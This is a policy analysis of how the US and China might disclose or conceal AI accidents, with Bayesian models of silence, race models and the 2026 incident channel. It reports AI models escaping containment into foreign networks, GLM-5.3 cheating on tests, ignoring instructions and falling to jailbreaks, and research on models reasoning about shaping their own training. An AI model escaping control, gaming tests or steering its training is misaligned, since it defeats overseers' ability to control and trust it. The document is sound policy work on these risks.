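A country that detects another's hidden AI accident may, like the country that caused it, have to choose between disclosure and secrecy. Shortly after Chernobyl, the CIA's *Implications of the Chernobyl Disaster* predicted pressure to share sensitive intelligence, and complained that the world would not consider protecting sources as important as sharing what they revealed. If Washington learned of a Chinese accident by reading a developer's messages, it might say nothing so that it could keep reading them. Beijing would then have no chance to correct Washington if it misinterpreted the accident.

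The country where the accident happened has further reasons to keep quiet. From a full account of how a model broke into a well-defended network, a rival would learn how capable the model was. Foreign spies could also use an explanation of how the model escaped to work out how to get into the system it escaped from. Secretive governments fear that rivals will study their accidents in this way. The CIA, for example, hoped to learn from Chernobyl how well Soviet civil defence would work in a nuclear war.

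A rival may also exploit the embarrassment. Jack Matlock of the US National Security Council staff advised against exploiting Chernobyl too openly but wrote that "there are ways we can capitalize on this indirectly".

Sometimes a government hides an incident because disclosing it would reveal a secret project. Admitting the cause of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk would have meant admitting that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In narrow military terms, the lie worked fairly well. The Soviet Union denied everything until its collapse, and meanwhile built a replacement facility in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

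The reasons for concealing an incident are strongest when the rival has noticed nothing. Once a model has entered the rival's systems, the rival has its own evidence, so silence protects fewer secrets and does nothing to counter the most hostile explanation. But a distrusted government needs more than an announcement to convince the rival that the incident was an accident. The best proof would be the training logs, which also reveal what the model can do, so to be believed the government would have to give up some of the secrecy it was trying to protect.

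### Would spies learn the truth anyway?

Intelligence services sometimes fail to discover what a rival is hiding, so concealing an incident can mislead them. Western analysts completely missed the Soviet production of biological weapons until news of the Sverdlovsk accident leaked, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. After Chernobyl, the CIA was disturbed to find that it had detected nothing before the Swedes did, although the disaster had unfolded over some three days in a region that NATO was supposed to watch for signs of war.

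Spies may learn more about AI companies than they did about Compound 19. A state could read a developer's internal discussions, as a hacker did at OpenAI in 2023, but it might find only the engineers' first guesses. A spy who read Alibaba's messages on the morning of the ROME alarms might have reported that an unknown intruder was attacking the company.

A rival can know what happened without knowing what was intended. In March 1980, American agencies agreed that anthrax had escaped from a military facility but disagreed about whether the facility was producing weapons. Intentions are harder to judge when an AI model is involved, because the developer's own staff may not know why the model acted as it did. Good intelligence would probably prevent the worst misreadings of an AI accident, but only if it arrived before the rival's planners had to act.

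### How American disclosures may look from abroad

A rival can also misread openness if it assumes an ulterior motive. In March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the American charges about Sverdlovsk as a plot to speed up the arms race. TASS was wrong about the anthrax, but the later "yellow rain" affair showed that its suspicion of American motives was not absurd.

A Chinese official could read an American company's account of an AI accident as a boast about its models' power, as marketing for investors, or as a pretext for new restrictions on Chinese AI. A disclosure that harms the company should be more convincing. OpenAI gave up about eleven days of frontier training in September 2026, and it admitted that its models had invented financial and historical data, which is unwelcome news for customers. A determined sceptic could still argue that describing agents as too clever to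 contain helps the company advertise them.

The December 5 statement by Anthropic and OpenAI about weaknesses in internet cryptography is easier to misread. In Beijing it could look like a warning, a threat, or a sign that American spies had a head start, since the companies told the US government first. The advice to switch to newer American standards could also arouse suspicion, because documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency had put a weakness into an American standard for generating random numbers. Britain's confirmation that the discovery was real would reassure few people in Beijing, because Britain is an American ally. Chinese cryptographers cannot check the discovery themselves while the companies withhold their methods.

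## What each rival can conclude about the other's safety

In most months, neither government detects anything unusual at the other country's AI laboratories, and nobody there announces an accident. Analysts in Beijing and Washington still have to judge how safely the other side is developing AI. The lack of news is some evidence that nothing went wrong, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the other country hides its accidents.

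### How much silence proves

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief given new evidence, and it is easiest to apply by counting cases. Suppose an analyst believes, before hearing any news, that a country has a 20 percent chance of a serious AI incident in a given year. Out of 100 such years, 20 would include an incident and 80 would not.

If the country is open and hides only 20 percent of its serious incidents, an analyst hears nothing in 4 of the 20 bad years and in all 80 good years. Only 4 of those 84 silent years contain an incident, so the chance that a silent year hides one is 4/84, or about 5 percent. If the country is closed and hides 90 percent of its incidents, 18 bad years and 80 good years are silent, and the chance is 18/98, or about 18 percent. The analyst would have estimated 20 percent before knowing whether the year was silent, so the closed country's silence hardly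 changes the estimate.

If p is the chance, before any news, that a country has an incident in a given year, and h is the share of incidents it hides, the chance that a year with no reported incident contained one is p × h / (p × h + 1 − p).

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows the true value of h for either country, and 20 percent may be generous to the United States, where OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. The result changes quickly if American companies hide more:

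| Share of incidents hidden | Chance of an incident after silence, if it was 20% before | Chance of an incident after silence, if it was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 70% | 15% | 41% |
| 90% | 18% | 47% |

If American companies hid 70 percent of their serious incidents, their silence would reassure Beijing only slightly more than Chinese silence reassures Washington.

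Silence is also weaker evidence of safety when developers fail to notice incidents, just as it is when they conceal them. Suppose developers in an open country notice only half of their incidents and publish 80 percent of those. The public then hears of 40 percent of all incidents, so hearing of none lowers the estimated chance that one occurred only from 20 percent to 13 percent, even though the developers hide just 10 percent of all incidents.

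When silence is such weak evidence, analysts end up believing roughly what they believed at the start. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes an example. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. They had almost no direct evidence, but they knew Iraq was good at hiding its programmes, so the lack of evidence did not surprise them. Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. The agencies were right that silence from a skilled concealer means little, but this meant their conclusion rested on their starting assumption, which they held with far too much confidence.

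### The penalty for openness

Counting published incidents can mislead an observer even more than silence does. If two countries each have five serious incidents a year, but one publishes 80 percent of them and the other 10 percent, the first appears to have four a year and the second one every two years. A careless observer would conclude that the more open country is eight times as dangerous.

A careful observer would divide each count by the share of incidents that the country publishes, which gives five in both cases. But the observer has to guess that share. If the closed country might publish anywhere from 5 to 25 percent of its incidents, one publication every two years could mean two to ten incidents a year. In 59 percent of years, that country would publish nothing.

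The closed country also has a reason to stay closed. If it began to publish 80 percent of its incidents, its apparent record would become eight times worse, even though its laboratories were as safe as before. Companies also look worse when they disclose more. Anthropic's system cards supplied most of the documented cases of AI agents misbehaving, so a simple count would make Anthropic look like the world's most dangerous developer. None of the Chinese companies in the review of thirty firms published detailed information about new risks, so they would look very safe.

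A shortage of Chinese incidents could also have an innocent explanation: Chinese AI may not be advanced enough to cause them. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. Xu suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". He seems to have taken the American warnings more as evidence of how far ahead American models were than of how dangerous they might be.

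### What the race models say about knowing a rival's strength

Xu's reaction raises the possibility that openness makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examined this with a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
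3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, the other teams receive 1 minus their "enmity". At an enmity of 0 they do not mind who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

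Armstrong and colleagues then calculated how much safety each team would choose if no team could do better by changing its choice alone. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
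| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both teams know everything, the leader drops its precautions just far enough that the other team has no reason to try to overtake it. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful. A reckless team then wins only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. That is why openness doubles the risk when the maximum capability is 3. Openness reduces the risk when enmity is lower and the range is narrow, although the paper's abstract includes no such exception to its claim that more information increases the danger.

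These results depend on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model of two states, the leading state wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference between the two scores and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, each state has an even chance whatever its score. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues used.

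In the main comparison by Emery-Xu and colleagues, open knowledge of both states' capabilities is safer than secrecy when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6. In a less decisive race, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so even closely matched states become careful. Secrecy does more harm in such a race because a weak state that cannot see how far behind it is keeps taking risks.

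Emery-Xu and colleagues use the "missile gap" as a historical example, suggesting that credible Soviet information might have prevented that arms race. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when US officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The American total still passed 1,000 by 1965, even though the mistake was known by then, so ignorance can explain only part of the build-up.

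It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when developers improve a technology they already understand, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Beijing developer Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, built its GLM-5.3 model partly by scaling up the previous version's fine-tuning recipe. But leads have been short. In September 2026, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities to build cyberattacks on its own, five months after Anthropic had announced the first model that could do so. A lead that a rival can close in five months may not decide much, unless a later advance lets the leader pull away for good.

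### Knowing how careful a rival is

Both models deal with knowledge of a rival's capability, not its safety. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertainty about safety levels in a footnote, as a refinement they left out. The teams in both models can deduce how carefully a rational rival of any given strength would behave, so they never mistake a careful rival for a reckless one, as real governments can.

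An incident report usually contains evidence about both capability and safety. Rivals learned from OpenAI's account of the agent that reached the internet on September 20 that it could get past a network filter and that the monitors caught it quickly. A spy who saw only the agent's traffic would have learned about the capability and might have assumed that nobody was watching.

The scoring rule in *Racing to the Precipice* can illustrate how such an assumption raises the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams are equally capable and one chooses a safety level of 0.8. If the other wrongly believes that its rival has dropped to 0.4 and lowers its own level to 0.4 to keep up, it wins, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent instead of 20 percent.

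Even correct information about a rival's safety could lead each side to take less care. A team that knew its rival's safety level was 0.8 could win by choosing 0.79, and the rival could answer with 0.78. Proof that a rival is careful reassures a government that mainly fears an accident, but a government that mainly wants to win may see a chance to get ahead by being less careful.

Beliefs about a rival's political system can also affect how much safety a country chooses. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a democracy racing an autocracy would choose less safety than one racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. They assume that a disaster harms an autocracy less, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid military casualties. China's leaders may fear an AI disaster more than this assumption implies, since an accident that embarrassed the Party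 could threaten its hold on power. If so, American developers who cut corners because they expected China to be reckless would be taking an unnecessary risk.

### Proof that also exposes

A government that wanted to prove its AI development was safe could let its rival inspect the laboratories. Coe and Vaynman explain why governments rarely agree to anything like this. In their model, one state promises not to build a weapon and another state monitors it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state could use what it learns to attack or win an arms race.

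Suppose the monitoring state needs at least a 60 percent chance of catching a violation, but the other state can safely allow only enough access for a 40 percent chance. No agreement can then satisfy both. If inspections revealed only violations, the two states could always find an acceptable level of monitoring, however little they trusted each other.

Iraq faced this problem in the 1990s. It obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, so it could not prove that it had disarmed. An outsider could easily mistake this kind of obstruction for a sign of guilt.

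Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press, where civilian companies own the relevant sites, with one where the government controls the press and the military runs the sites. Inspectors would come across many more secrets that the government wanted to keep in the second state. By this reasoning, Beijing would give up more than Washington by opening an AI laboratory, even if the two laboratories were equally safe. American laboratories would risk more trade secrets, however, because the developer with the most advanced model has the most for a visitor to copy.

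AI is also harder to inspect than the weapons that past treaties limited. Coe and Vaynman note that warships are large and easy to distinguish from civilian vessels, while cyber weapons resemble ordinary software. A careless training run uses the same kind of computers as a careful one, so an inspector might have to read the code and logs to tell the difference.

Coe and Vaynman studied arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they looked at limits on weapons rather than proof of safety. A developer may be able to prove some facts about safety without revealing much about capability. It could, for example, let foreign experts watch a drill in which its monitors try to catch a staged escape by an old model. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections in the few cases where they thought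 these would expose little else.

### What each side believed in 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that leading AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the idea. China's foreign ministry dismissed it as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank.

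Much of the Chinese scepticism concerned American motives. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who argued that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. Two days later, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the American companies of trying to protect their market dominance. It pointed out that they were still acquiring computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a fair observation about their conduct, but it does not show that they are wrong about the danger.

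Other Chinese sceptics trust the state to stay in control. A *New York Times* article, which also appeared in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), suggested that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. This confidence seems excessive, because officials can act only once they know about the problem, and the developer might not have to report it. Cutting off China's internet would also not shut down a copy of the model on a foreign server.

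Chinese policy is less dismissive than these comments suggest. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks that worried Anthropic's researchers. An updated official safety framework warns that AI development may become self-accelerating, according to Thorbecke. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) noted that Beijing released the framework while rejecting a slowdown on American terms. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "Development is paramount", but also argued for rules to make AI systems trustworthy.

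Many Americans draw a conclusion about China from much less evidence. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument that America should slow down but cannot unless China does, and China won't. Thompson often heard it from people in the AI industry who first admitted that they were not experts on China. Even if they are right about China's pace, it does not follow that Chinese developers are careless. SCSP reported that President Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in September that he still intended to outpace China. An analyst in Beijing who reasoned the same way would conclude from this that American developers were careless too.

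The two countries at least describe many of the same dangers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared 44 government and company documents in their original languages and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. But the documents were collected in April 2024, before Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which was one of the main American sources. Documents are also weak evidence of practice, because a company can publish a list of risks and then ignore it.

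### Tests that need no disclosure

Outsiders can learn something about Chinese AI safety without help from any Chinese company or official, because many Chinese developers release their models as open weights. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computers and publish how it behaves.

GLM-5.3 underwent several such tests in autumn 2026. On September 17, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Fasano and colleagues then found that simple techniques defeated its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but did not work against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and so has an interest in this comparison, but anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3.

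The independent company Irregular also found reasons for concern about GLM-5.3. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that it got some of its correct answers by cheating.

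Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests AI models for deception, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its present actions might influence its later training. It did so unprompted, in test tasks that did not mention training. Højmark and Newman (2026) call this "update-aware reasoning" in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. A model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, keep those goals and act on them after release. In their examples, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developer wanted.

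These results are much stronger evidence about the finished model than about how carefully Zhipu works. The company delayed publishing the weights until about two weeks after launch because of the cybersecurity risk, so someone there had considered the danger. Its own online service may also have filters that a downloaded copy lacks.

Tests of a finished model cannot show whether it escaped during training, whether a thief took an earlier version or how the developer responded. Højmark and Newman guess that the update-aware reasoning developed while the model was learning to earn rewards in training. If so, Zhipu's logs may contain earlier examples, but outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers noticed them. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to study models throughout training, and urge developers who find such reasoning to disclose it. Outside tests also miss any model that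 a developer keeps for its own use, including one it judged too dangerous to release.

Chinese researchers cannot test the best American models in the same way, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights private. They can only query a model through its developer's service, where the developer sets the filters and can close the account. Beijing therefore depends more on what American companies choose to publish, and many Chinese commentators already suspect those companies' motives.

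## Notifying the other government: the incident channel agreed in 2026

A government that learns of an AI accident on its own territory can tell its rival directly, so the rival's analysts don't have to infer what happened from incomplete information. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such messages. By early December, they had not publicly settled what they would report through it, who would answer it or how fast.

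### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The agreement grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on May 19 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke more narrowly of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

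Incident alerts came up publicly on September 20, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026), while Chinese state media mentioned only talks on issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal and that the talks did not cover chip export controls.

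The White House announced an agreement late on September 25, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, and the Chinese government confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
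| Its next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. But the Chinese government kept writing "AI". The term usually means a system far more capable than any human, and under that definition "SI incidents" would exclude every AI accident so far. The White House evidently didn't mean this, but an official could use the ambiguity to avoid sending an embarrassing notice. Neither government defined "incident" either.

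The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Guo said on September 28 that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it was willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). A simple alert line is compatible with both positions, but a treaty with binding duties probably isn't.

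On November 10, Bessent described the plan in more detail, saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing models before release, and said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what either side should do after one, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

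Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the channel. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent described a different agreement, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

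It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The leaders discussed AI that month, and either government could count their conversation as the exchange. But neither appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or said that the channel has opened.

### What researchers proposed

Before the September agreement, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, produced a more detailed design. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, proposes a voluntary line between civilian agencies, limited to technical facts. The line would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft or misuse by non-state actors, and accidents whose effects cross borders. Attacks attributed to a state, arguments over blame, and exchanges of intelligence would be handled elsewhere.

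Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department handle the American side of the channel, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already has testing agreements with the main American developers. The foreign ministry and the CAC, the internet regulator, could handle the Chinese side. The two sides would exchange routine messages between emergencies so that the staff know each other and the equipment works. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for a "habit of talking".

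Karson and Koh want a new line because the existing ones are slow, lack AI experts and tend to fail when relations are bad. A call on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice. China did not answer American calls on a separate hotline between the two capitals in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan. China also left the military line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

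The 1999 case most resembles an AI accident. Washington wanted to tell Beijing that the apparent attack was a mistake, which it blamed on faulty maps, but President Jiang Zemin did not take President Clinton's call until a week after the bombing. Faster equipment would not have helped. Civilian control might not have either, because the hotline already linked the two governments rather than their armed forces. Karson and Koh have a better case for routine contact between technical staff. A junior official can acknowledge a list of network addresses without appearing to accept an apology, which a president cannot easily do.

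Excluding state attacks is sensible if the aim is to keep the channel small, but the exclusion is hard to apply during an emergency. Officials who discover an intruder in a power grid don't yet know whether a state sent it. A government whose developer had an accident can report it as one with little trouble. The exclusion is harder on the government that finds the intruder, because the obvious thing to ask is "Is this yours?", which is a question about attribution.

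Karson and Koh also define an incident as something that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response", which would leave out most near misses. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo, proposes numerical triggers instead: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour. Governments would report within 48 hours, describing the model, the failure, whether anyone had contained it, its effects and the planned response. These triggers leave less room for argument, but they would also miss a model's escape that did no damage.

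A US–China channel would not warn other countries affected by an incident. For example, EconoTimes reported that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. Karson and Koh accept this limitation because a channel with fewer participants would be easier to run, but they leave open adding others later.

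### Two older duties to notify

Governments have accepted duties to tell each other about dangerous accidents before. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. They rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, after SARS. The AI channel has much less detail so far:

| | Nuclear convention (1986) | Health regulations (2005) | AI channel (published terms) |
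|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers notice? | An accident with an actual or likely radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | A "yes" to two of four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread abroad, could it lead to travel or trade restrictions? Some diseases, including SARS, always count | A "serious" incident, in Bessent's words |
| How soon? | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | No published deadline |
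| What must the government tell? | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, the likely spread, radiation measurements and protective measures | Where possible, laboratory results, the source of the risk, numbers of cases and deaths, and measures taken | Not specified |
| Whom does it tell? | States that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The World Health Organization (WHO) | The other government |
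| Can others start the process? | The IAEA can ask, but the convention gives it no power to investigate | The WHO can act on outside reports and ask the state to verify them within 24 hours | Not specified |
| Is there a fine for silence? | No | No | No |

The nuclear convention failed in a small case in 2017. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No government admitted to a release when the IAEA asked, so other countries knew something had happened only because their instruments could detect it. In 2019 a team led by Olivier Masson, a French radiation specialist, concluded that the source was probably the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia, which Russia denied. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government could also have argued that the convention did not require notice.

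China's conduct at the start of COVID-19 tested the health regulations more severely. On December 31, 2019, the WHO's office in China found the Wuhan health commission's announcement on the commission's website. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day, and they provided it on January 3, after the 24-hour deadline for a reply. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but nobody published the genome until January 11. The regulations let the WHO ask questions without waiting for a notification, but the WHO could not compel full answers.

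Prompt notification can also harm the country that gives it. South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, on November 24, 2021. Within days the United States, Britain and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that expected new export controls after admitting an AI accident would have a similar reason to delay.

The health regulations are the better template for AI incidents because they can require notice before anyone is harmed. An AI model that escapes and enters foreign computers is unusual and has already spread abroad, so it meets two of the regulations' criteria. The nuclear convention works best when other countries can measure what crossed the border. The nearest equivalent for AI is the logs of the organisations the model entered, but some of the companies Anthropic's models reached noticed nothing.

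### A government can pass on only what it knows

Any notification depends on what the sending government has learned and whether it believes the information. If the nuclear convention had existed in April 1986, Moscow could have complied at once and still given Sweden the mistaken first report that the Chernobyl fire was out. A wrong diagnosis could do more damage with AI. Alibaba's engineers first guessed that the ROME incident was caused by an intruder in the network. If the company had told officials this, Beijing might have used the channel to ask Washington about a suspected American attack.

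Some made-up numbers show how much information could be lost along the way. Suppose developers notice 80 percent of serious incidents and tell their government about half of those. The government passes on 60 percent of what it hears, and the rival government believes 70 percent of what it is told. The rival then learns of and believes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 17 percent, of the incidents. If both governments passed on and believed everything, the figure would rise only to 40 percent. If instead the channel stayed the same but developers reported 90 percent of the incidents they noticed, it would rise to about 30 percent.

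Karson and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is weak in both countries, but argue that work on the channel should not wait until that is fixed, because setting up a channel also takes time. That seems right, provided nobody treats the channel as a substitute for domestic reporting.

Suppose the hypothetical research model has reached computers in the other country, and its developer has shut it down before anyone is harmed. A message about the incident could stop before it reaches the other government.

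| Step | Chinese developer, American computers | American developer, Chinese computers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff recognise the escape | They may take it for an intruder or a network fault | The same |
| The developer tells an authority | Chinese rules probably don't require it, since the damage is small | California requires it only if the model deceived the developer in a sufficiently dangerous way; no federal law requires it |
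| The news reaches the office that runs the channel | A provincial CAC office must pass on only the two gravest tiers of incident | California may tell the federal government, but does not have to |
| The government sends a notice | Leaders may fear embarrassment or new American restrictions | Officials may not want to reveal what the model can do |
| The rival answers and believes it | Washington may suspect a cover story | Beijing may not answer, as in 1999 |

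In either direction, a notification is most likely to fail before word of the incident reaches the developer's own government. That country's foreign ministry would then have nothing to send, even if it were willing to notify the other side.

An organisation whose computers the model entered could also start the process by reporting the intrusion to its own government. If an American hospital did so, Washington could ask Beijing about it, and the CAC could then question the developer within hours, even though the developer had not been required to report the incident. If a Chinese company found an American model in its network, Beijing could ask Washington, and CAISI could call the few American laboratories able to build such a model, though they might refuse to answer.

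A duty to answer questions promptly could therefore achieve more in this case than a duty to volunteer information. The health regulations contain a duty to answer, but neither government has announced one for AI. Such a duty would be useful even if officials could at first say only that they did not know and were checking, which is safer than a hasty denial.

### Could a channel do harm?

Officials might take the absence of messages as a sign that no serious incident has happened. With the numbers above, only 24 percent of serious incidents would produce a message. If an analyst thought there was a 20 percent chance of a serious incident in a given year, a year without messages should lower that estimate only to 16 percent. Both governments can manage this danger as long as they remember how many incidents go unreported through the channel, but a politician who has just announced a safety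 agreement has little incentive to remind people.

A false notice would be more dangerous than silence, because a state could launch a cyberattack and then report a runaway model, hoping that the victim would hold back while the attack continued. The victim should keep defending its systems whatever the notice claims. A useful notice would contain details that the recipient can check against its own logs, such as the addresses the model used, the times it was active and the files it left behind. These details could show that the sender knew a great deal about the intrusion and was helping to end it, but they could not prove that the intrusion was an accident, because an attacker would know the same things.

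Suspicion of spying is harder to remove, because a notice reveals something about the sender's models and a question reveals what the other side has detected. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Karson and Koh's voluntary design also lets each government decide what to leave out. Both approaches reduce what a spy could learn, but a notice without the training logs is less convincing. The governments could still use the channel to share the basic facts needed to stop an intrusion, even if they could not use it to establish why the intrusion happened.

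Karson and Koh worry most about political bargaining. China has demanded concessions for joining earlier arrangements, and it cancelled several series of military talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They argue that neither side will use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it about equally. They see some sign of this belief in Xi's repeated warnings about "technological loss of control" and in the Trump administration's greater concern about advanced models.

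Shared fear gives both governments a good reason to set up a channel, but it is less likely to ensure that someone answers in a crisis. Beijing presumably valued its hotline in 1999 but didn't answer it, because doing so would have been politically damaging that week. The Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 was a little more encouraging, because the leaders discussed AI even though the United States had announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips three days earlier. However, they were not dealing with an accident at the time. Bessent also said after the meeting that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, so a Chinese official who reported that a model had escaped could expect Washington to treat the report as proof of the danger.
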